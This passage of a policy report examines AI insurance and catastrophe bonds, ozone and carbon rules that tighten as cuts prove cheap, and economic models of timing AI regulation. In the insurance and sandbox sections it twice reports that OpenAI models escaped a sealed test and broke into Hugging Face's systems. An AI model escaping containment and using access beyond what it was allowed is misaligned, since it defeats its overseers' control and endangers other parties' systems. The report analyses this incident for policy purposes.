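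A small market for AI insurance has grown up in the gap. Munich Re, for example, will insure an AI system against falling below an agreed accuracy. Specialist policies have limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned in the filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The table compares the available or proposed cover with some actual and possible losses.

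| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy, per customer | $25–50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million |
| Proposed first AI catastrophe bonds, five developers together | $350–500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | $10 billion |
| Largest catastrophe private insurers could absorb | Low tens of billions |
| AI disaster imagined by Trout and colleagues, direct damage only | $100 billion |

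### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the firms rely on one AI model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average is the same, but the insurer needs almost 80 times as much money in reserve. Real AI losses probably lie between these extremes, though three companies supply over 80% of the foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that businesses build on.

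Catastrophe bonds draw on a much larger pool of money than insurers have. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that each developer sponsor its own bond. It assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a premium of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would hold between $350 million and $500 million. The developers would pay five to seven times the expected payout.

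An AI disaster big enough to trigger the bonds would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose on both at once. The proposal suggests that they could bet against technology shares to protect themselves, but whoever took the other side of that bet would then bear the loss. Jamaica's payout came from investors whom the hurricane had not harmed. In an AI disaster that hit many countries, the people paying would be among the victims, so much of the payout would only shift losses from some victims to others.

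### What counts as an AI disaster

A storm's pressure is easy to verify, and the US National Hurricane Center, which publishes it, has no stake in the bond. AI has no equivalent measure. AI Frontiers lists three kinds of trigger. Court-awarded damages are accurate but can take years to determine. An industry-wide total of AI losses avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but it weakens each company's incentive to be careful. A technical event, such as an AI system acquiring resources without permission, would allow quick payment if anyone could define an event that reliably indicates catastrophe.

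An incident in July 2026 shows how hard that is. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own models, which had escaped from a sealed test. They took no customer data. A bond triggered by unauthorised access might have paid in full for an event that did little damage, which is basis risk in the opposite direction from Beryl. The public learned the cause only because OpenAI disclosed it. If a bond's payout or premium depends on the developer's own reports, the developer has a reason to shape them.

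Even when everyone agrees that harm occurred, the cause may be unclear. Trout and colleagues note that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from how a customer set it up. Insurers also cap their payments per event, so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. It would be even harder to decide how many events had occurred if a flawed model gave bad advice to 10,000 firms over six months.

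### Proposals for compulsory cover

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Under the American nuclear scheme, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Allen objects that there are only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas firms have built AI models into millions of business processes.

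*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. The requirement would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and would bar them from relying on a subsidiary that insures only its parent. For losses too large for any private insurer to cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers and charge them fees based on expert estimates of the risk. This addresses a problem that compulsory private cover leaves unsolved: a company has too little reason to worry about very large harms because it cannot pay its victims once it is bankrupt. The fees would still depend on experts agreeing about probabilities, and they may not agree under deep uncertainty.

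### Could premiums make AI safer?

An insurer that pays for accidents wants fewer of them. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, and refuse cover to those who ignore its standards. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that this would help most where developers' own incentives for safety are weakest because they are racing each other and competitors share the benefits of safety research. The best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated the annual chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated it at 1 in 20,000.

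The doubts come mainly from cyber insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked security superficially, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Trout concedes that some insurers brought in lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the policyholder to avoid creating evidence of negligence, but replies that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections. Allen also wants insurance to play this role but takes the cyber record as a reason to build shared standards and incident data first.

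Low coverage limits also weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. An insurer that has promised at most $300 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so its premium gives a developer no extra reason to prevent the larger one. The safety-linked bond premiums in the AI Frontiers proposal would be small too. If a poor safety score doubled a developer's $10 million payment, the penalty would be $10 million a year for a company that, according to the proposal, already spends hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Cover on the scale of the nuclear scheme's $13 billion layer would give insurers and competitors a much stronger reason to check one another's safety, but each member of a five-developer mutual would have to raise $2.6 billion after an accident, possibly just as its share price collapsed.

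## Ozone and carbon rules that tighten when cuts prove cheap

Two environmental policies can be tightened when cutting pollution turns out to be easier than planners expected. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its members tighten its limits by a vote at one of their meetings, and they have done so many times. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in the northeastern United States, has a reserve designed to withhold permits when their price is low. The reserve has never withheld a permit, though the states have tightened the market in other ways.

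### The 1987 ozone target

Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, would release chlorine in the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. When 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs, unusual winds or the solar cycle had caused the thinning.

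As a compromise, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20% below those levels from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of them had ten more years. Two thirds of the members could cancel the 50% step if they also accounted for two thirds of consumption, and a separate clause let members go further.

That clause sets out the adjustment procedure. Expert panels report to the members at least every four years. There are now three, covering the science, the environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, so its members know which substitutes work in a factory. After an assessment, any member can propose new limits or dates, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. Members try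 to reach consensus, and if they can't, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority. At first that majority had to represent at least half of all consumption. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced the consumption requirement with one for majorities among both the developing countries and the rest.

The result binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. By default it takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends it out, according to the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

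### From halving CFCs to ending them

Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 found that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were most abundant. In March 1988 a NASA-organised international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. DuPont, the largest producer, announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. The table shows how later findings changed the limits.

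| Meeting | What experts had found | Main change | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs cause the hole, and a 95% cut by 2000 is feasible | Industrial countries end CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) by 2000 | Adjustment |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ozone is also thinning in spring and summer, and substitutes are arriving early | End CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994 | Adjustment |
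| Vienna, 1995 | Less harmful interim substitutes (HCFCs) still damage ozone | Lower the cap on HCFCs | Adjustment |
| Montreal, 2007 | Replacing HCFCs sooner would help ozone and the climate | Developing countries end HCFCs by 2030 instead of 2040 | Adjustment |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs, the ozone-safe substitutes, are strong greenhouse gases | Industrial countries cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 | Amendment |

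Some of these changes were very small. The Vienna decision, reproduced in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the HCFC cap. Governments would be unlikely to reopen a treaty for that if every parliament had to approve the change.

Bad news about ozone and good news about substitutes both pushed towards tighter limits, so their effects are hard to separate. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that halving CFC use within ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal was to end production by 1996, and the estimate had fallen to $2.45. For every 100 kilograms of original use, the old plan would have cost $177.50 and the new one $245, so doubling the cut raised the estimated cost by 38%. If members had kept the 50% target, the cheaper substitutes would have saved them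 $55 per 100 kilograms of original use but protected no additional ozone.

### What an adjustment cannot do

An adjustment can only change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both procedures in London in June 1990. The adjustments to CFCs and halons took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added two solvents and created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, took effect in August 1992. It took until 2014 for every member to ratify the four amendments of the 1990s.

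Companies replaced many CFCs with HFCs, which contain no chlorine but trap heat. Several countries first proposed limiting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol in 2009, and members took seven years to agree on the Kigali amendment. It took effect in January 2019, and more than 160 countries had ratified it by 2025. Members can now tighten the HFC limits by adjustment, without another amendment.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out has slowed global warming, though this benefit played little part in the original agreement. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2010 that the Montreal Protocol was avoiding about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, five times the yearly target of the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time. That comparison assumes that CFC use would otherwise have kept growing. Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that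 a world without the Montreal Protocol would be about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, with 0.8°C of that coming from ultraviolet damage to plants that absorb carbon. The scientific panel estimated in 2022 that the Kigali amendment alone would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Did the procedure cause the success?

The phase-out could have several other explanations. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and these companies could expect to sell the substitutes. American producers also preferred an international rule to a national law that would bind only them.

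The benefits were also so large that some countries would have acted alone. The EPA estimated that the original protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from deaths avoided. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each country following its own interest. The timing supports this view too. President George H. W. Bush announced in February 1992 that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995, and the Copenhagen meeting agreed on the same date nine months later.

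Substitutes for CFCs were ready for only some uses when the treaty was signed in 1987. Spray cans had easy alternatives, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, went into commercial production only around 1990. Electronics firms also discovered after the signing that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Companies had a stronger reason to look for such alternatives once they knew the market for CFCs would shrink, but nobody can say how much of this innovation would have happened without the treaty.

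Methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil, is a useful comparison because it fell under the same treaty and adjustment procedure and also had few producers. In 1997 members agreed that industrial countries would end most uses by 2005. But strawberry and tomato growers argued that the alternatives did not work well enough, and for 2005 the United States received exemptions equal to 37% of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions shrank over the following years but lasted for more than a decade. The number of producers therefore matters less than whether users have a good substitute, which a vote could not provide.

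The procedure's clearest contribution was to move the legal deadline for all members at once, including countries that would not have led. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join, and the fund made compliance affordable for poor countries. Together, these measures probably spread and sped up a phase-out that a few rich countries already wanted. A procedure that makes limits easy to change can also be used to weaken them. This danger matters more for AI safety thresholds, which a later section covers.

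### A carbon cap that responds to price

RGGI has no such vote in its auctions, because its rules change the supply of allowances automatically. The market covers fossil-fuel power plants of at least 25 megawatts in ten states from Maryland to Maine, and in Virginia, which left after 2023 and returned in July 2026. A plant needs one allowance for each short ton (907 kilograms) of carbon dioxide it emits. The states cap the number of allowances, sell most of them in auctions every three months, and let plants save unused ones.

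Under a fixed cap, extra emissions cuts in one place don't lower the total. Suppose a state pays for solar panels, so its power plants burn less gas and need fewer allowances. The allowance price falls, and plants elsewhere buy the spare allowances and emit more, either now or later. Economists call this the waterbed effect.

RGGI had this problem from its start in 2009. Cheap natural gas displaced coal, emissions fell well below the cap, and prices stayed low. Potomac Economics, which monitors the market, reports in its *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025) that 140 million surplus allowances were in circulation by the end of 2013. The states responded in a scheduled review by lowering the cap from 165 million allowances in 2013 to 91 million in 2014, then subtracting much of the surplus from later sales. RGGI puts these subtractions at 139.5 million allowances for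 2014 to 2020 and 86.8 million for 2021 to 2025. Together they equal nearly three years of allowances at the 2025 cap.

Reviews are slow, so the states also looked for a rule that would respond within a single auction. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues tested one in *Expanding the Toolkit* (2017), using computer simulations and economic experiments. The states adopted it in 2021 as the emissions containment reserve. If the auction price would fall below a trigger price, participating states permanently withhold up to 10% of their yearly allowances. Maine and New Hampshire do not take part. In *Comments on the proposed WAC 173-446* (2022), Burtraw and Shobe told Washington State regulators, who were planning something similar, that the reserve speeds up emission cuts when the price shows they are cheap.

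An older rule, the cost containment reserve, does the reverse. Since 2014 it has let the states sell a fixed number of allowances on top of the cap when the price rises above a higher trigger. In 2026 the low trigger is $8.41 and the high one is $18.22.

### One auction, with numbers

In the auction of 11 March 2026, the states first offered about 18.2 million allowances, and 52 bidders asked for about 60 million. Bids above $18.22 were enough to buy the whole offering, so the states added about 7.8 million allowances from the cost containment reserve, which also sold out. Every winner paid $24.99. According to Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 71* (2026), 34 bidders bought 26.1 million allowances for about $652 million. Without the extra supply, the same bids would have produced a higher price.

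The states have never had to withhold allowances, but June's figures show how it would work. The states offered 18.3 million allowances and could have withheld up to 7.3 million. If bids of at least $8.41 had covered only 15 million, the states would have withheld the other 3.3 million and sold the 15 million at $8.41. If such bids had covered only 8 million, the states would have withheld the full 7.3 million and sold 11 million at a lower price, down to a minimum of $2.69.

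### 49 million released, none withheld

| Year | High trigger price | Extra allowances sold (million) | Withheld at low prices (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 | No such rule |
| 2015 | $6.00 | 10.0 | No such rule |
| 2016–2020 | $8.00 to $10.77 | 0 | No such rule |
| 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2022 | $13.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 | 0 |
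| 2026, to June | $18.22 | 7.8 | 0 |

The states have sold about 49 million extra allowances and withheld none. The 15 million they sold in 2014 and 2015 turned out to be unnecessary and added to the surplus, which the states then had to subtract from later caps.

The environmental group Acadia Center criticised both triggers after the auction of March 2024, when allowances sold for $16.00. Its *RGGI 63rd Auction* (2024) argues that the states had meant the high-price reserve for extraordinary circumstances but were now using it in consecutive auctions, and that the low trigger, at $7.35, was less than half the market price. The criticism of the low trigger is fair. Its designers set it after years of low prices and let it rise by 7% a year, but the market price rose faster. The low-price reserve could then respond only to a collapse in prices, and any smaller fall in the cost of cutting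 emissions only made allowances cheaper for buyers.

### Costs that surprise upward

By the June 2026 auction, the price had reached $35.00, and the states had already sold the entire high-price reserve in March. The price rose even though about 60 million surplus allowances were in circulation, so buyers were presumably worried about future scarcity. In May, RGGI (2026) had warned that a long period of high prices might require changes to the program. After the June sale, RGGI (2026) announced that the states would consider further measures to keep electricity affordable. In September the price reached $37.65, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026).

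The states had already decided on larger reserves. In July 2025 they finished a review begun in 2021, and its changes take effect in January 2027. The cap that year will be 69.8 million allowances instead of the planned 75.7 million, and it will fall to 9.0 million by 2037. The review also replaces the low-price reserve with a minimum price of $9.00. The old rule could withhold only a limited share of allowances, but under the new one no allowance will sell below the minimum, and the states have promised to remove unsold allowances from circulation. In the example with only 8 million strong bids, they would withhold 10.3 million allowances instead of 7.3 million. The new rule responds more strongly when cuts are very cheap, but the price would have to fall 76% from September's level to trigger it.

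The response to high prices is much closer to taking effect. From 2027 the states will offer 11.75 million extra allowances a year at $19.50 and another 11.75 million at $29.25. If prices stay at September's level, plants and investors will buy all of them, and the ten states that carried out the review will sell 93.3 million allowances in 2027, more than their 2025 cap of 81.3 million. By 2037 the two reserves together will be more than twice the size of the cap. RGGI calculates that the cap would fall by 60% from its 2025 level if the states sold every reserve allowance each year, compared with 89% if they sold none.

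### Europe's version

The European Union's Market Stability Reserve, which started in 2019, responds to the number of surplus allowances rather than their price. Under rules adopted in 2023, the EU withholds 24% of the surplus from auctions over the following year if the surplus exceeds about 1.1 billion allowances, and releases 100 million allowances if it is below 400 million. Burtraw (2025) points out that such adjustments come only after a delay, whereas RGGI's rule changes supply within the same auction.

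The slower rule has had much more effect. At the start of 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion allowances from its reserve, nearly two years' worth of emissions from the plants and airlines its carbon market covers. One reason is that the European surplus was already above the threshold when the reserve began, while RGGI's price never came near its low trigger. A weakness of counting surplus allowances is that a recession creates a surplus just as cheap technology does, and the rule responds to both in the same way.

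### Why tightening on good news pays

This example applies the gain test from the start of the report to a simplified cap. Suppose avoiding a ton of emissions is worth $20 to society and is forecast to cost $18, but could turn out to cost $8 or $28. The normal cap requires plants to avoid 100 million tons, and a flexible rule can change this by 10 million. Net benefits are in millions of dollars.

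| Rule | Forecast cost, $18 | Cheap, $8 | Expensive, $28 | Average of the two surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 200 | 1,200 | −800 | 200 |
| Loosen when expensive | 200 | 1,200 | −720 | 240 |
| Tighten when cheap | 200 | 1,320 | −800 | 260 |
| Both | 200 | 1,320 | −720 | 300 |

Under the fixed cap, the average of the surprises equals the forecast result, so there is no gain from surprise. The rule that does both gains 100. In general, if q is the change in tons and λ is the size of the cost surprise, the gap is:

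gap = q × λ

This formula doesn't include the value of avoiding a ton, so people who disagree about climate damage can still agree that the two-way rule has a convex payoff. The example assumes that each extra ton costs the same to avoid, but in practice the cost usually rises as plants cut more, which reduces the gain.

A rule that only loosens is more doubtful, because its result depends on what avoiding a ton is worth. In 2023 the EPA put the damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide at $190, or about $170 per short ton. At that value, avoiding a ton is worthwhile even at a cost of $28, and each ton that the states let plants emit is a loss. The average over the two surprises would then be 710 below the forecast result. A tighter cap in every case would be better still. So far the auction reserves have only loosened the cap. The states tightened it during the reviews, by removing surplus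 allowances.

### Who gains and who pays

When the states tighten their carbon rules because cuts cost less than expected, the climate benefit is spread across the world, and people near the power plants also breathe cleaner air. Electricity customers in the region pay for it by giving up part of the saving that cheaper cuts would have brought them. Owners of nuclear, wind and solar plants also benefit, since a higher allowance price raises the price of electricity and their plants don't need allowances.

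When costs are higher than expected, customers pay more and the states receive more money. In June the states sold 30% fewer allowances than in March but raised almost the same amount, $642 million. *Climate cash is about to pour into East Coast states. Here's why* (Aton and Zhang, 2026) describes the windfall as money that states can use to cut emissions or lower bills. Most of it is a transfer from customers, so it isn't a gain for society, although spending it on home insulation or rebates can return some of it. The states also earn money from the high-price reserve, about $196 million in March, which gives them a reason to set its trigger price too low.

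If a state left the market, its customers would still pay RGGI costs through the regional wholesale price of electricity but would no longer benefit from the auction money, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI)* from Connecticut DEEP, the state's environment and energy department. This helps keep states in the market when prices are high. The states have not yet had to defend withholding allowances to keep prices up when customers could have paid less.

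## Regulating AI now, waiting, or building the power to act

A government that might regulate AI, like a city that might build a desalination plant, can commit now, wait, or prepare so that it can commit quickly later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Writers on AI policy have used this reasoning to argue for passing no new laws, releasing AI systems early to find out what harm they do, testing them on a few users first, or spending heavily on government expertise.

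### The case for passing no law yet

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) argues that the pacing problem, the common worry that technology moves faster than law, is often no reason to hurry. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. He argues that regulators hold a real option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule gives up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to make up for the loss.

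Rinehart adds that existing law still applies to AI while regulators wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and agencies can already use consumer protection and product recall powers. He also concedes that waiting has a downside for companies, because the regulator's flexibility leaves them uncertain about what they will have to comply with.

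Waiting to regulate is worth more when a mistaken law would be hard to undo, as American federal laws are. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026). But the difficulty of passing laws also means that Congress may fail to pass a good one when it wants to, so the value of waiting depends on the chance that the government can act in time.

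An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose AI rules cost 30 in lost innovation and would prevent a harm of 100 if AI turns out to be dangerous. Call the chance of danger m, and the chance that a government which waits can act in time q. Then:

expected cost of waiting = m × [q × 30 + (1 − q) × 100]

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Rules now | Wait, always in time | Wait, in time half the time | Wait, never in time |
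|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 25 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 39 | 60 |

At a 40% chance of danger, waiting is better if the government would act in time in more than 36% of cases. At a 60% chance, that threshold rises to 71%.

Rinehart wants federal rather than state law to deal with speculative risks. That gives the option to act to the level of government least able to use it. By April 2026, California and New York had passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. Rinehart also thinks that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if somebody has the time and the power to respond.

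*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard working paper by Gibson and Tang (2025), uses the same theory but leans the other way. It treats regulation itself as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government that passes a rule can also keep its flexibility, provided it monitors the results and is willing to reopen the decision. Because ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that may be near-existential, Gibson and Tang also consider break-even analysis, which asks how likely a harm must be for a rule's expected benefits to match its costs. In the example above, that probability is 30%. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution.

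The disagreement is largely about what to do while everybody is still learning. The answer depends on which mistake is easier to correct, and lawmakers have some control over how easily a rule can be corrected. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues for what it calls strategic forbearance, but it also recommends that future AI regulations expire after a set time and be reviewed periodically. If a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it, a mistake lasts only a few years, which removes much of the reason for waiting.

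### Learning by releasing

A regulator may learn very little by waiting, because nobody learns how people will use an AI system while it stays in the laboratory. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this with a planner who decides how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability µ, AI is harmful and also causes damage d, which is larger than b, so a planner who knew about the harm would stop adoption.

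In the main version of the model, the planner learns whether AI is harmful only from its use. If AI is harmful and 40% of potential users adopt it, there is a 40% chance that the harm comes to light before the second period. Full adoption is certain to reveal any harm.

Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Full release has an expected result of b − µd in the first period, which may be a loss. In the second period, the planner continues only if AI has proved harmless, which is worth δ(1 − µ)b, where δ is the weight on the future. Releasing to everybody is therefore worthwhile if:

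µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Without any learning, the limit would be b/d. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.) The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
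|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A planner who thinks AI is 35% likely to be harmful would still release it to everybody if that decision could be reversed, and accept a loss on average in the first period in order to learn. If adoption is permanent, a fairly optimistic planner slows down, while a mildly pessimistic one allows some use that would otherwise make no sense. (Gans's printed formulas allow some permanent adoption up to a 33% chance of harm. Above about 29%, though, the expected result is negative, and the planner would do better to allow none.)

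The conclusion changes if scientists can find the harm without releasing the technology. The planner then has no reason to release early to learn, and an optimistic planner facing a permanent decision should delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time and find that gradual adoption is best. Gans's main contribution is to show how much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about whether learning requires release.

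Each kind of learning is realistic for different harms. Gans thinks laboratory results carry over well when the thing tested behaves the same way outside, as with drugs or building materials, and badly when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everybody uses it. By contrast, testers can find out whether a model helps people write cyberattacks without releasing it to the public, so a release would teach them too little to justify the risk.

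Several assumptions make early release look better than it probably is. One is that any harm appears within one period. The planner treats the absence of bad news as good news, so a slow harm would make it wrongly more confident that release is safe. Another is that release can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded.

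Even when all the assumptions hold, learning from use can never quite double the chance of harm that a planner should accept under the formula. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.19%.

### Testing on a few users first

A company can also release an AI system to only some users, and it may disagree with the regulator about the risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models both possibilities. One developer sells a system to households over two periods. Each additional user adds to a harm of unknown size that falls on everybody. The developer bears little of the harm and is more optimistic about it than the regulator. Selling to a limited group in the first period may produce public evidence about the harm, and this is more likely with a larger group.

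Without regulation, the developer releases the system too widely. Under the best policy, the regulator permits full release at once if it expects the system to do more good than harm. Otherwise it first limits release to a trial of a set size, reviews the evidence, and then approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Regulators call this controlled trial a sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same.

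The size of the trial depends on a formula:

trial size = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1 / (1 − α))

N is the size of the whole population, κ is the size of the smallest trial group certain to produce evidence, and α describes how quickly the benefit of adding users diminishes. Λ is the expected future gain from the evidence divided by the expected loss on each trial user. For example, suppose N is 100 million, κ is 10 million and α is 0.5. If the regulator puts Λ at 0.1, the best trial has 2.5 million users and a 50% chance of producing evidence. A more optimistic developer who puts Λ at 0.2 would choose 10 million users, four times as many.

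### Why a tax on harm falls short

Economists usually prefer to tax a harm and let companies decide how to respond. In this model, a tax on actual damage works if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. If the developer thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does, it expects too small a bill. Suppose a company earns 5 from each user, and each user has some chance of causing a harm of 100. If the regulator puts that chance at 10% and the developer puts it at 1%, the regulator expects a bill of 10 per user and the developer expects 1, so the developer goes ahead. Bankruptcy makes this worse, since a company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns.

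The regulator could instead tax developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That can stop a harmful general release in the second period, because a tax that takes all the revenue leaves no reason to sell. A tax works less well for the trial, because an optimistic developer expects good news from testing and therefore tests on too many people. To correct this exactly, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could reduce their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Under a single tax rate, developers with different beliefs choose trials of different sizes, while a cap on users produces the right size whatever they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could copy the cap by confiscating revenue from any developer that departs from the right number of users.

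The result favours regulators partly because the model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs and assumes that no developer is more pessimistic than society. If the optimistic developer is right, the cap holds back a useful product. The regulator also has to estimate N, κ, α and Λ, and the model leaves out the chance of getting them wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes and liability do better where developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them less.

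A more serious problem for advanced AI is that harm in the model is proportional to the number of users. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test and needed no users. A cap on customers would not prevent that kind of accident, so a sandbox for such systems also needs limits on what they can access.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as evidence that companies will limit a release to learn from it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to a restricted group before any wider release. But one voluntary trial doesn't show that companies choose the trial size society would want, and the paper's model predicts they will usually choose a larger one.

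If a release is irreversible, the two-stage policy becomes a single decision to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. That special case ignores the second period, so it is stricter than Gans's version. A partial release can be worthwhile even when nobody can undo it, as the 45% in his table shows, because the evidence still helps the planner decide whether to expand.

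### Radical optionality

Gans's planner and the regulator in the sandbox model can collect evidence, understand it and stop a release. Few governments can do all of this for advanced AI. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build these abilities as fast as possible.

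Winter and Bullock's plan rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real chance AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. The third is that a technology with serious military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist. Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, although the urgency of their plan depends on it.

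Under their first measures, developers would report safety tests and security precautions to a government office and publish what is not sensitive. A federal rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Whistleblower protection would cover employees who report a serious danger even if no law has been broken, since few laws deal specifically with AI. Government testers would examine the most capable models, both for the results and to gain experience. Agencies would also help companies protect model weights from theft, because a government loses control of a dangerous model once a foreign state has a copy.

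Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock still think it gets far too little. They suggest faster hiring, better pay, and a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies.

They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but the model would still have fallen below the bill's threshold. An agency could have changed the threshold within months, while California would have needed a new law.

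*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written by a venture investor, compares companies that deploy AI now, run a small pilot, or wait. Uncertainty raises the value of both piloting and waiting, but waiting builds no skills. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Radical optionality applies a similar idea to governments, for which the pilot would be years of reading reports and testing models.

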